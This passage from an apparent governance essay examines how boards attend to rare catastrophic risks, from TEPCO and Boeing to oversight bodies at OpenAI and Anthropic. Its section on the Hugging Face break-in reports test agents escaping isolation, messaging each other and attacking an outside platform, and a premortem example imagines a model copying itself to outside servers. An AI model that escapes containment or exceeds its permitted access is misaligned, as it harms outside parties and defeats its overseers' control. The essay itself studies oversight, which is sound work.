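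Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld Muto's acquittal on criminal charges. Both the High Court and the Supreme Court doubted that the 2002 warning was solid enough for the executives to have foreseen the disaster.

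Whatever the legal answer, Muto understood the estimate, doubted it and postponed a decision. The board never formally considered that choice. A rule that sent certain estimates to the board, such as any that put water above the level of the reactor buildings, would have brought this one to the directors within weeks, although they might well have agreed with Muto.

### Boeing before and between the crashes

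Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. The fullest account of what Boeing's board did comes from a ruling in a Delaware shareholder lawsuit, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). The ruling came at a stage when the judge takes the shareholders' allegations as true, so the account is one-sided, though it draws on the board's own papers.

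From 2011 to August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. According to the shareholders' complaint, the committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. A former director had remarked that the board had no tools for overseeing safety. The shareholders alleged that the directors focused instead on rapid production and profit.

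Investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The finding stayed among the people developing the plane. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for safety and no rule about what managers had to report to it, so there was no obvious way for the finding to reach directors.

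The directors knew about the first crash, but the board didn't hold a conference call about it until almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to postpone any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs. The second plane crashed the following month. According to the shareholders, the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a legal and public relations problem and accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe.

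### A legal duty to monitor central risks

Shareholders could sue Boeing's directors because of a rule named after Caremark, a health care company. The rule comes from Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies. In 1996 a judge there said that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings important information about legal compliance to the board. A board can break this duty by having no such system, or by having one and consciously ignoring the information it provides.

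Judges rarely let claims that directors had failed in their oversight go far until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream, and allowed the claim to proceed. In the three years from 2019, judges refused to dismiss four more such claims, one of them against Boeing, according to Sidley's *Board’s Good-Faith Oversight of “Mission Critical” Risks Insulates Directors from “Caremark” Claim* (2022).

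The duty does not directly protect the people who get hurt, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to seek compensation in other ways. The settlement also created an Aerospace Safety Committee on the board and required at least three directors to have expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety.

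### When the minutes are silent

Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect the company's records. If the minutes and board packs do not mention the central risk, they offer this as evidence that directors never discussed it. The judge in the first Boeing case accepted this reasoning. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) explains that she assumed any evidence in the directors' favour would have appeared in the papers Boeing handed over.

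The inference is a fair basis for deciding whether a case should continue, because the company controls the records and could produce one that helped its case. It is weaker as historical evidence, because minutes often leave out what people said. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made the formal record more important by restricting most inspections to documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board.

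The rulings in *Marchand* and the first Boeing case came before any trial and decided only that the claims could continue. Blue Bell's directors were the first to go to trial, in February and March 2026. The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that monthly board meetings produced detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). His account was very different from the complaint's. But directors' testimony also raised doubts about how the company reported warning signs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), which still predicted that the directors would probably win.

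Other recent rulings suggest that it is easier to allege that directors had no oversight system than that they deliberately failed to respond. In September 2025, a Delaware judge allowed a claim that the directors of Teligent, a drug company that had collapsed, had no adequate system for overseeing compliance with drug regulations, but dismissed the claim that they had ignored red flags (Sidley, 2026). *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

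### The door plug

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and never put them back. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the claim in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

By then the board had begun discussing airplane safety at every meeting, and the Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the blowout. Managers reported on inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left in aircraft, retaliation against staff who raised concerns, and poor record-keeping. The shareholders spent 95 pages describing these reports and argued that nearly all were red flags. Boeing's lawyers replied that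 "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and the judge agreed. Directors at HBOS had the same difficulty with their red highlighting.

Two of the reports relate closely to the missing bolts. Employees sometimes certified work they had not done properly, and managers told the board in 2023 that two years of effort had not yet meaningfully improved the problem. The judge treated this as a continuing risk that managers were working on. The board's papers also mentioned letters and notices from the aviation regulator about compliance. Some of the regulator's actions since 2019 had concerned Boeing's rules for recording removed parts, and the workers who took out the bolts had not recorded their removal. But the shareholders could not show that the papers told directors what the notices were specifically about.

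The warning therefore got much further than any warning about the 737 MAX's software had, but a summary then left out its content. A director could have learned it by asking what the regulator's notices were about. Nothing in the ruling suggests that this board lacked time for safety. One accident cannot show whether the new committee prevented others, and large manufacturers will always have some defects to report.

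### Attention or paperwork

After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to record their active engagement with reported risks as it happens. Wachtell Lipton (2026) similarly calls a good-faith effort, "appropriately documented", a protection against liability. A company can follow this advice by having directors ask harder questions or by recording more of the easy questions in the minutes.

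The duty to have a reporting system still seems likely to draw boards' attention to risks they had not been monitoring. To show that it has such a system, a board needs someone to write reports and a meeting at which it receives them, and Boeing's board had neither for airplane safety before 2019. The effect would have been worse if the judge had accepted the 95 pages as proof of bad faith, because directors would then have faced less legal risk with fewer reports.

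Once a board has a monitoring system running, its oversight duty requires much less. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) explains that courts treat a board's response to what it learns as a business judgement and defer to it unless directors acted in bad faith. Judges also distinguish legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but they have wide freedom to accept a danger that no law forbids.

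The board's duty under Delaware law mainly addresses failure to pay attention to a risk and hardly restricts a deliberate decision to accept it. If TEPCO had been a Delaware company, a board that read the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, questioned Muto about it and recorded a decision to wait three years for the engineers would probably have met its duty, unless the plant was already breaking a safety rule.

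## Who oversees catastrophic risk at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic created special oversight bodies with powers that bank risk committees do not normally have. They did so before any comparable disaster, whereas Boeing's board set up a safety committee only after two crashes. The other large AI developers mostly rely on ordinary board committees and groups of managers.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

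The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation, meaning that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this structure in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the change, has tracked the concessions since. Under one of them, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. The bank risk committees that Congress required after the financial crisis had no comparable duty to the public.

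The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees how the business develops and releases its models, and can require safeguards or halt a release. When the committee became independent of management in September 2024, Fortune (2024) listed four members: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

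According to Fortune (2025), Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend every board meeting of the business and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Christiano is a non-voting observer at those meetings. His appointment to the Foundation's board also seems to satisfy another of the concessions, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to find a second director who serves only the Foundation. Most of the other Foundation directors sit on both boards. They can quickly pass a warning from one board to the other, but they also have to judge plans they may have just approved in their other role.

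The committee rarely makes the first decision about a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior managers accept or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees their decisions. Like most boards, the committee therefore usually considers questions that managers have already framed.

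Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Researchers who count directors' questions and objections would call this an active committee, but the number of models it reviewed is not public, so it is unclear whether two formal requests is a high rate.

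The committee's members all work part-time, and how often they meet isn't public. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

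### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic divides oversight of catastrophic risk between its board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove a share of the board that grows over time to a majority.

The trust reached that majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic emphasised his experience in a heavily regulated industry. Palazzolo, a reporter at *The Information*, listed seven directors in May, so the trust's appointees held at least four seats. Two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company. The others come from venture capital, software, streaming, pharmaceuticals and corporate finance. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the board had no outside member who was mainly an AI researcher.

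The trustees have more background in public policy. Neil Buddy Shah chairs the trust, and Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who served in three presidential administrations and helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. Under the safety policy in force in 2025, Anthropic consulted the trust before changing the policy and sent it reports on new models' dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The trustees could therefore learn about a danger without relying on directors to tell them.

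The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is over appointments. That suits a months-long disagreement about the company's direction, but it is a slow way to influence a decision that managers must make within a week. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, presented the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a way to adjust corporate governance to AI's risks.

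Critics doubt that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the trust's legal terms might leave it without real power, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic has acknowledged that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. In 2026 Kingston, who teaches business ethics, asked whether the trust elected a majority of the board as promised, and his answer was only a qualified yes. The trust has not yet had a public dispute with investors that would show who prevails.

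### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet's board is the highest overseer of Google DeepMind, and the board's audit and compliance committee handles major risks along with the accounts. Under DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went to councils of managers, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks).

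Microsoft's board assigned oversight of responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee. Under the company's 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework*, executive officers or people they appoint decide whether a risky model can go ahead. Meta's 2025 framework also left these decisions to senior managers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who wanted to stop him.

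Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, planned in its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* to make individual employees responsible for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Making one person responsible for a problem can prevent departments from leaving it to each other, but that person still needs a way to raise it with the directors when managers disagree.

These boards divide their time between AI and other businesses, such as search advertising, cloud computing, social networks or rockets. Listed companies normally publish how many meetings their main committees hold, but not how long directors spend discussing catastrophic AI risk.

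### What the law requires of directors

Laws passed in 2025 and 2026 require AI companies to write down how they manage catastrophic risk. Most of these laws cover what a company must publish in more detail than what its directors must do.

| Rules | When they apply | Requirements that affect oversight |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal governance; report critical incidents within 15 days; give staff an anonymous way to report dangers |
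| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Give a board committee or another independent body responsibility for overseeing systemic risk |

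California's law comes closest to giving staff warnings an automatic route to the board. At least once a quarter, large developers must share anonymous staff reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any director accused in a report. This could get a warning past a manager reluctant to forward it, although it may arrive three months late.

The EU code goes furthest in dividing responsibility. One body should oversee systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, and separate managers, such as a head of research, should be responsible for managing it. An executive outside the core business should support and monitor risk management, and internal auditors or others should check it. Banks similarly separate their chief risk officers from their trading desks. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and xAI signed only the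 chapter on safety and security.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically for the Californian law and the EU code. The framework makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Two bodies may catch problems that one would miss, or each may assume that the other is watching.

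Before releasing a model, OpenAI must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. This could help outsiders tell whether directors accepted a risk deliberately or overlooked it, since a director who reads and approves the document has accepted the risk with some understanding of it. But under the framework, OpenAI commits only to showing the committee changes to the rules, not the justification for each model.

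Not For Private Gain considers the new framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies mainly to models OpenAI has released outside the company. This limit matters because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI says the two documents work together and that the older one can go beyond what the law requires.

### Ten weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face disclosure

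In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents were supposed to work in isolation but had been exchanging messages since 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages in May but did not understand what they meant.

On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. About 700 of some 1,200 agents then took part in the weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. About a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. It disclosed its role on 21 July, ten weeks after the messages began.

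People near the problem therefore noticed it several times. In May they misread it, much like the organisations Barry Turner described, which missed signs that did not fit their beliefs about danger. The June decision is closer to acceptance, because staff had connected the activity to an evaluation and let it continue, although they clearly underestimated what could follow. OpenAI could have treated the crash in early July as a near miss, but at first treated it as a fault to repair. As with the bank failures, hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were at the time.

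It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee during those weeks. If nobody did, the company needed a rule about what staff must report upwards, and more agenda time would not have helped. If members had heard about earlier escapes from test environments and let the testing continue, the problem was their judgement of the risk. The committee's first publicly known involvement came after the break-in, when OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

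Managers then made large changes to training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither announcement mentions the committee, so its part in the pause and the restart is not public.

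OpenAI also introduced an escalation trigger, under which automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, whereas in June staff had to find a reason to stop. OpenAI's description of the system gives no threshold at which anyone must tell the committee.

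### Whether bad news can travel upwards

A committee without its own staff depends heavily on the people inside the company who study dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. If the specialists did disperse, it may have been nobody's job to combine their findings into one report for directors.

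In October, after OpenAI fired them, safety employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the company allowed. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, so we can't tell from it whether the dismissals were justified. But fear among staff could keep a warning from reaching the committee, however much time its members had. Anonymous reporting under the Californian law may help if employees trust it.

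### A shelved model, a faulty report and a delay

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market, which is good evidence that its safety tests can affect a commercial decision. The committee's role is not public, so the case doesn't show whether the committee had any influence. Its members may have demanded the decision, approved a recommendation from managers, or heard about it afterwards.

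METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

A director who relied only on the August report would have underestimated the speed, even after reading it carefully. UBS's directors had a similar problem when their risk reports left out much of the bank's mortgage holding. Another hour with the August report would have helped only if someone had questioned its figures. METR helped by re-examining the evidence. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Directors and trustees could still ask to see this material, but it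 is not public whether they did.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei sits on the board, so at least one director was closely involved. It is not public whether the other directors or the trustees asked for the delay, approved it or discussed a longer one.

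The delay may have hurt Anthropic without changing the wider danger much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate depends on assumptions about how the company and its competitors respond, and extra time for security could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

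### The business competing for directors' time

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest share offering on record. A listed company has to prepare quarterly results, keep investors informed and maintain an audit committee of independent directors. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its directors need to consider financing on that scale carefully, since a mistake could threaten the company.

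OpenAI's boards also have many demands on their attention. The company is reportedly planning its own stock market listing for 2027 or sooner. Eight state attorneys general sued it in October over alleged harm from ChatGPT, and California sued over the Hugging Face break-in in November. The restructuring added an annual public report on progress towards the mission, training for directors who sit on both boards, and regular meetings with the attorneys general. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year and still had no chief executive in September.

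Each new safety law adds frameworks to approve, deadlines to check and incidents to classify. Some of this work is real oversight of catastrophic risk, but directors of AI companies could end up checking the wording of a safety framework when they meant to discuss the danger. Chairs of bank risk committees estimated that regulatory matters took about half their meeting time.

OpenAI's committee has some protection from other demands on its time, because it handles only safety and security and does not have to approve the accounts. Members who also sit on the business's board have less protection. Suppose such a director gives OpenAI 288 hours a year, the most that David Walker's proposal for British bank directors implied. If a stock market listing, lawsuits and financing take 200 of those hours, the director has about an hour and 40 minutes a week for everything else.

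### Disagreement about the probability

Catastrophe may not be as remote here as it seemed in earlier examples of board neglect. When he joined OpenAI's committee, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He called these figures subjective in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* and did not claim to have a model that produced them. Together they imply a risk of almost 6% a year in the second and third years, if the catastrophe has not already happened.

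Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction within a decade was more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly. Hubinger works closely with the technology and may see dangers that outsiders miss. But he also chose a career devoted to those dangers, which could make him more pessimistic than equally knowledgeable people who chose other work.

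Other forecasters have given much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The lower figure averages about 0.005% a year. These forecasts are old by the standards of AI, and they concern extinction, whereas Christiano's estimate covers a loss of control that might leave many people alive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events and no tested theory from which to calculate them.

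The estimate of yearly risk can change what a sensible board does. In the earlier invented example, with a yearly risk of 1%, an hour spent on the catastrophe was worth $10 million to the company, half as much as an hour of routine business. At Christiano's 4%, it is worth $40 million, twice as much as routine business, so a board that served only shareholders should take up the risk.

If the risk were 0.005% a year, the same hour would be worth only $50,000 to the company. The original example assumed that society would lose $500 billion, which is far too little for human extinction. With a loss of $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output, the hour would still be worth about $100 million to society. A very low estimate of the risk can therefore justify shareholders in neglecting it, but not the rest of society.

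Christiano's argument also suggests that the risk may not build slowly. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years, after which progress might become very fast. If it does, the causes of a disaster would still accumulate beforehand, but perhaps within the time between two board meetings.

### Tallarita's doubts about corporate governance

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, a 2023 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued against relying on company boards for protection from catastrophic AI risk. He wrote that traditional governance does not protect the public and that even unusual structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive.

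In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board exercised its clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board cannot easily use its formal powers if the company's staff, money and computing equipment might go elsewhere.

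If Tallarita is right, better agendas address only a small part of the problem. Directors could fully understand a danger and still let the company continue, because stopping would lose the market to a competitor or anger investors. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee are meant to change those incentives by giving power to people who do not profit from a release, but the companies still need revenue and capital.

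The events of 2026 are partial evidence against Tallarita's view. OpenAI's committee delayed two models, the company shelved another, and Anthropic postponed training soon after its listing. OpenAI's directors also have a legal duty to put the mission first on safety and must answer to attorneys general. This combination of private governance and public authority may resist commercial pressure better than the board that dismissed Altman did.

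But these decisions all delayed or withdrew particular models, while the companies kept building more capable ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about six weeks after it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Although Christiano is a member of the committee, he accepts part of Tallarita's case. He thinks developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level requires domestic and international coordination.

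Kolter testified that nobody resisted the committee's delays. This is encouraging, but if managers agreed with the delays, the committee did not have to overrule them. A stronger test would be a long and expensive halt that the chief executive, the investors and much of the staff opposed.

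## Measures to protect time for rare catastrophic risks

An AI company's board can protect time for catastrophic risks by changing its agenda, the information it receives or the way its directors argue. These measures mainly address inattention and would change little where directors had already accepted a danger. Researchers have tested almost none of them against rare catastrophes, so the evidence comes mostly from banks, experiments and inquiries.

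### Clearing the agenda

The easiest way to gain time is to approve routine items in one vote. The chair lists items that nobody expects to discuss, such as minutes of earlier meetings, minor policies and standard contracts, and directors read the papers beforehand. Any director can take an item off the list for discussion. The Israeli minutes contained many such items. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) would similarly have bank boards review only significant company-wide policies and leave lesser ones to managers.

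An important item can end up on a board's list of routine items to approve without discussion. At an AI company, for example, a change to the test score at which a model counts as dangerous could look like a minor policy update. The board can guard against this by keeping certain subjects off the list, including any change to a safety threshold.

At the start of the year, an oversight body can also reserve hours for rare risks and fit other business around them. March and Simon's theory supports this, because a reserved session gives an open-ended task a date. But boards do not always keep such commitments. ASIC found that Australian boards approved charters for their risk committees and then did not follow them. Wood's *Risk committees under scrutiny after Lehman collapse* reports that Lehman Brothers' finance and risk committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007. Even if the sessions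 take place, managers can fill them with general presentations that lead to no decision.

### What six reserved hours displace

Suppose a board holds eight three-hour meetings a year, or 24 hours in all. Chairs of American risk committees estimated that regulatory matters took 53.7% of their meeting time. At that rate, regulation takes up

24 × 0.537 = 12.9 hours

and leaves 11.1. The full board of an AI company might spend a smaller share on regulation than a bank's risk committee does, though new safety laws will probably increase it. The table shows what happens if the board reserves six hours for rare risks and cuts its other business in proportion. The way the 11.1 hours are split in the second column is invented.

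| Use of the 24 hours | No reserved time | Six hours reserved | Six hours reserved, routine items in one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory work | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Rare catastrophic risks | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Strategy and products | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Results and financing | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Appointments, pay and everything else | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Reserving six hours uses 54% of the time left after regulation. The time for strategy, financing and everything else falls from 10.6 hours to 5.1, or about 38 minutes per meeting. Some of the lost discussion would have been valuable, especially at a company with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's. The last column shows the result if a single vote on routine compliance items saves 15 minutes per meeting, which returns two hours to other business.

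The board could also meet for longer, since its limited meeting time is partly its own choice. Six more hours would increase that time from 24 hours to 30, but the increase equals only about 2% of the 288 hours a year that David Walker's proposal implied for some directors of large British banks.

How the board divides the reserved time also matters. Four 90-minute sessions would let directors examine one danger in depth each quarter. Spreading the same six hours over all eight meetings would give them 45 minutes each time, enough for an update but probably too little to work out how a failure might unfold.

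### Committee or full board

A safety committee could do much of this work outside the board's 24 hours. Directors in Israel and India were more likely to ask questions in committees than in full board meetings. But requiring American banks to have risk committees did not clearly reduce their risk, and other directors may know less about a danger once a committee handles it. David Clark, a bank director whom Wood quotes, warned that layers of committees can make people complacent because they believe someone will catch the risk.

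Inviting the whole board to committee meetings is a partial solution, but ASIC found that the Australian companies rarely made the extra directors formal members, so most of them had no vote. Committee members may also lack the knowledge to question specialists. Deloitte's *What's next for bank board risk governance* (2017) reviewed the charters of risk committees at large banks and found that no American charter required training for members.

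The evidence does not clearly favour either arrangement. The committee could reasonably examine the technical evidence while the full board settles conflicts between safety and revenue, such as how long to delay a model. The committee would then need to give the other directors its reasons and doubts as well as its recommendation.

### Getting the warning to directors

Reserved time helps little if directors spend it searching their papers for warnings. Staff can list dangers from most to least severe in a short report, and explain what has changed, how confident they are and what decision they need from directors. ASIC preferred this kind of report but did not test whether it reduced losses.

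Ranking risks by loss multiplied by probability can hide rare ones. A manager who lowers the estimated chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% can move it far down the list, and several years without a catastrophe would not prove the estimate wrong. Ranking risks by how much harm they could do, and giving the probability separately, is safer. The report could show that probability over both one year and several years, because experiments found that the period affects people's choices.

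A safety officer with direct access to directors can tell them what the report leaves out. More than eight in ten of the American charters that Deloitte reviewed provided for regular reports from the chief risk officer to the risk committee, and about as many allowed the committee to meet risk executives privately. Deloitte cautions that committees may not do everything in their charters. The direct evidence that access reduces losses comes from very few banks.

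An officer who depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion may be reluctant to criticise the company even in private. Nearly three-quarters of the American charters therefore gave the committee a role in approving changes to the officer's position and reviewing their pay and performance. Holding a private session at every meeting also helps, because nobody has to explain why they asked for one. The chair should record the subject and any agreed action, since even a frank conversation may otherwise not be followed up.

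Outside reviewers can check what both the officer and other managers tell the board. Bob Mark, a former chief risk officer at the Canadian bank CIBC, once advised the board of the energy trading firm Entergy-Koch. He told Wood that he spent significant time before each meeting going through the information managers planned to present, then helped directors interpret it and asked questions himself. Because this is Mark's own account, it is better evidence of what the job involves than of how well it worked. METR's correction of Anthropic's August risk report is stronger evidence that an outsider can find something a careful reader would miss.

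A reviewer at an AI company would need to see unpublished test results and give their findings to directors before managers could soften them. The arrangement is weak if managers control the reviewer's fee and access. Directors can reduce that problem by choosing the reviewer themselves and agreeing in advance that only the board can end the contract.

### Imagining the failure and arguing against the plan

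Directors may have good information and still not think through what it implies. In a premortem, they imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. The chair might ask them to suppose that it is December 2027 and that one of the company's models copied itself to outside servers six months ago. Each director writes an explanation alone, and the group then looks for things that staff could check today. Writing alone first may bring out facts that only one director knows.

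In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people wrote longer and more concrete explanations of an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as only possible. But longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate. A vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable, and directors may only imagine a repeat of the last disaster.

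Simple questions can have some of the same effect. Mark suggested to Wood that a good director in 2007 might have asked what would happen to a bank's super senior mortgage holdings, and to everyone else who held them, if house prices fell by 20%. The financial firms that came through that year in better shape had also used hypothetical scenarios more in their stress tests.

A board can also name one member to argue the opposing case, so that criticism becomes part of someone's job. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert who testified to Congress about Lehman, thought bank directors did not understand the credit business and did not want to admit it. A director whose job was to ask basic questions could have done so without embarrassment.

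The experimental evidence on appointing a dissenter is discouraging. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate. Assigning each Dutch board member a candidate to represent also did not help groups choose the best candidate. The chair should therefore give the role to someone who already has doubts, if possible, and rotate it so that colleagues don't learn to ignore one person.

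### AI progress between meetings

Most of these measures still depend on when the board next meets. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, after *t* months the horizon will have grown by a factor of

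2^(*t*/3.6).

The longest horizon METR reported for public models was 27 hours.

| Time between discussions | Growth in the time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3-fold | 36 hours |
| Three months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| One year | Tenfold | 272 hours |

Directors who review AI risk once a year would therefore face models with ten times the horizon of those at the previous review. The danger may not grow at the same rate. METR's tasks are largely about software, so the trend is probably a better guide to cyberattacks than to some other threats. The trend could also slow.

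An escalation trigger starts a discussion when the evidence changes. For example, managers might have to tell the safety committee within 48 hours if a model escapes from a test environment, or if AI research speeds up beyond what the safety plan assumed. If such an event is equally likely on any day, it will happen on average six weeks before the next quarterly meeting. The time horizon will grow by about a third in those six weeks, compared with about 1% in 48 hours.

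TEPCO's tsunami estimate and the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in show why such a rule could be useful, though neither case proves that directors would have acted. Triggers cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, so the board still needs some regular sessions to look for others. Managers can also weaken a trigger by changing how they measure the risk, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did with interest-rate risk, so any change to the threshold or the test behind it should require the committee's approval.

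### What false alarms cost
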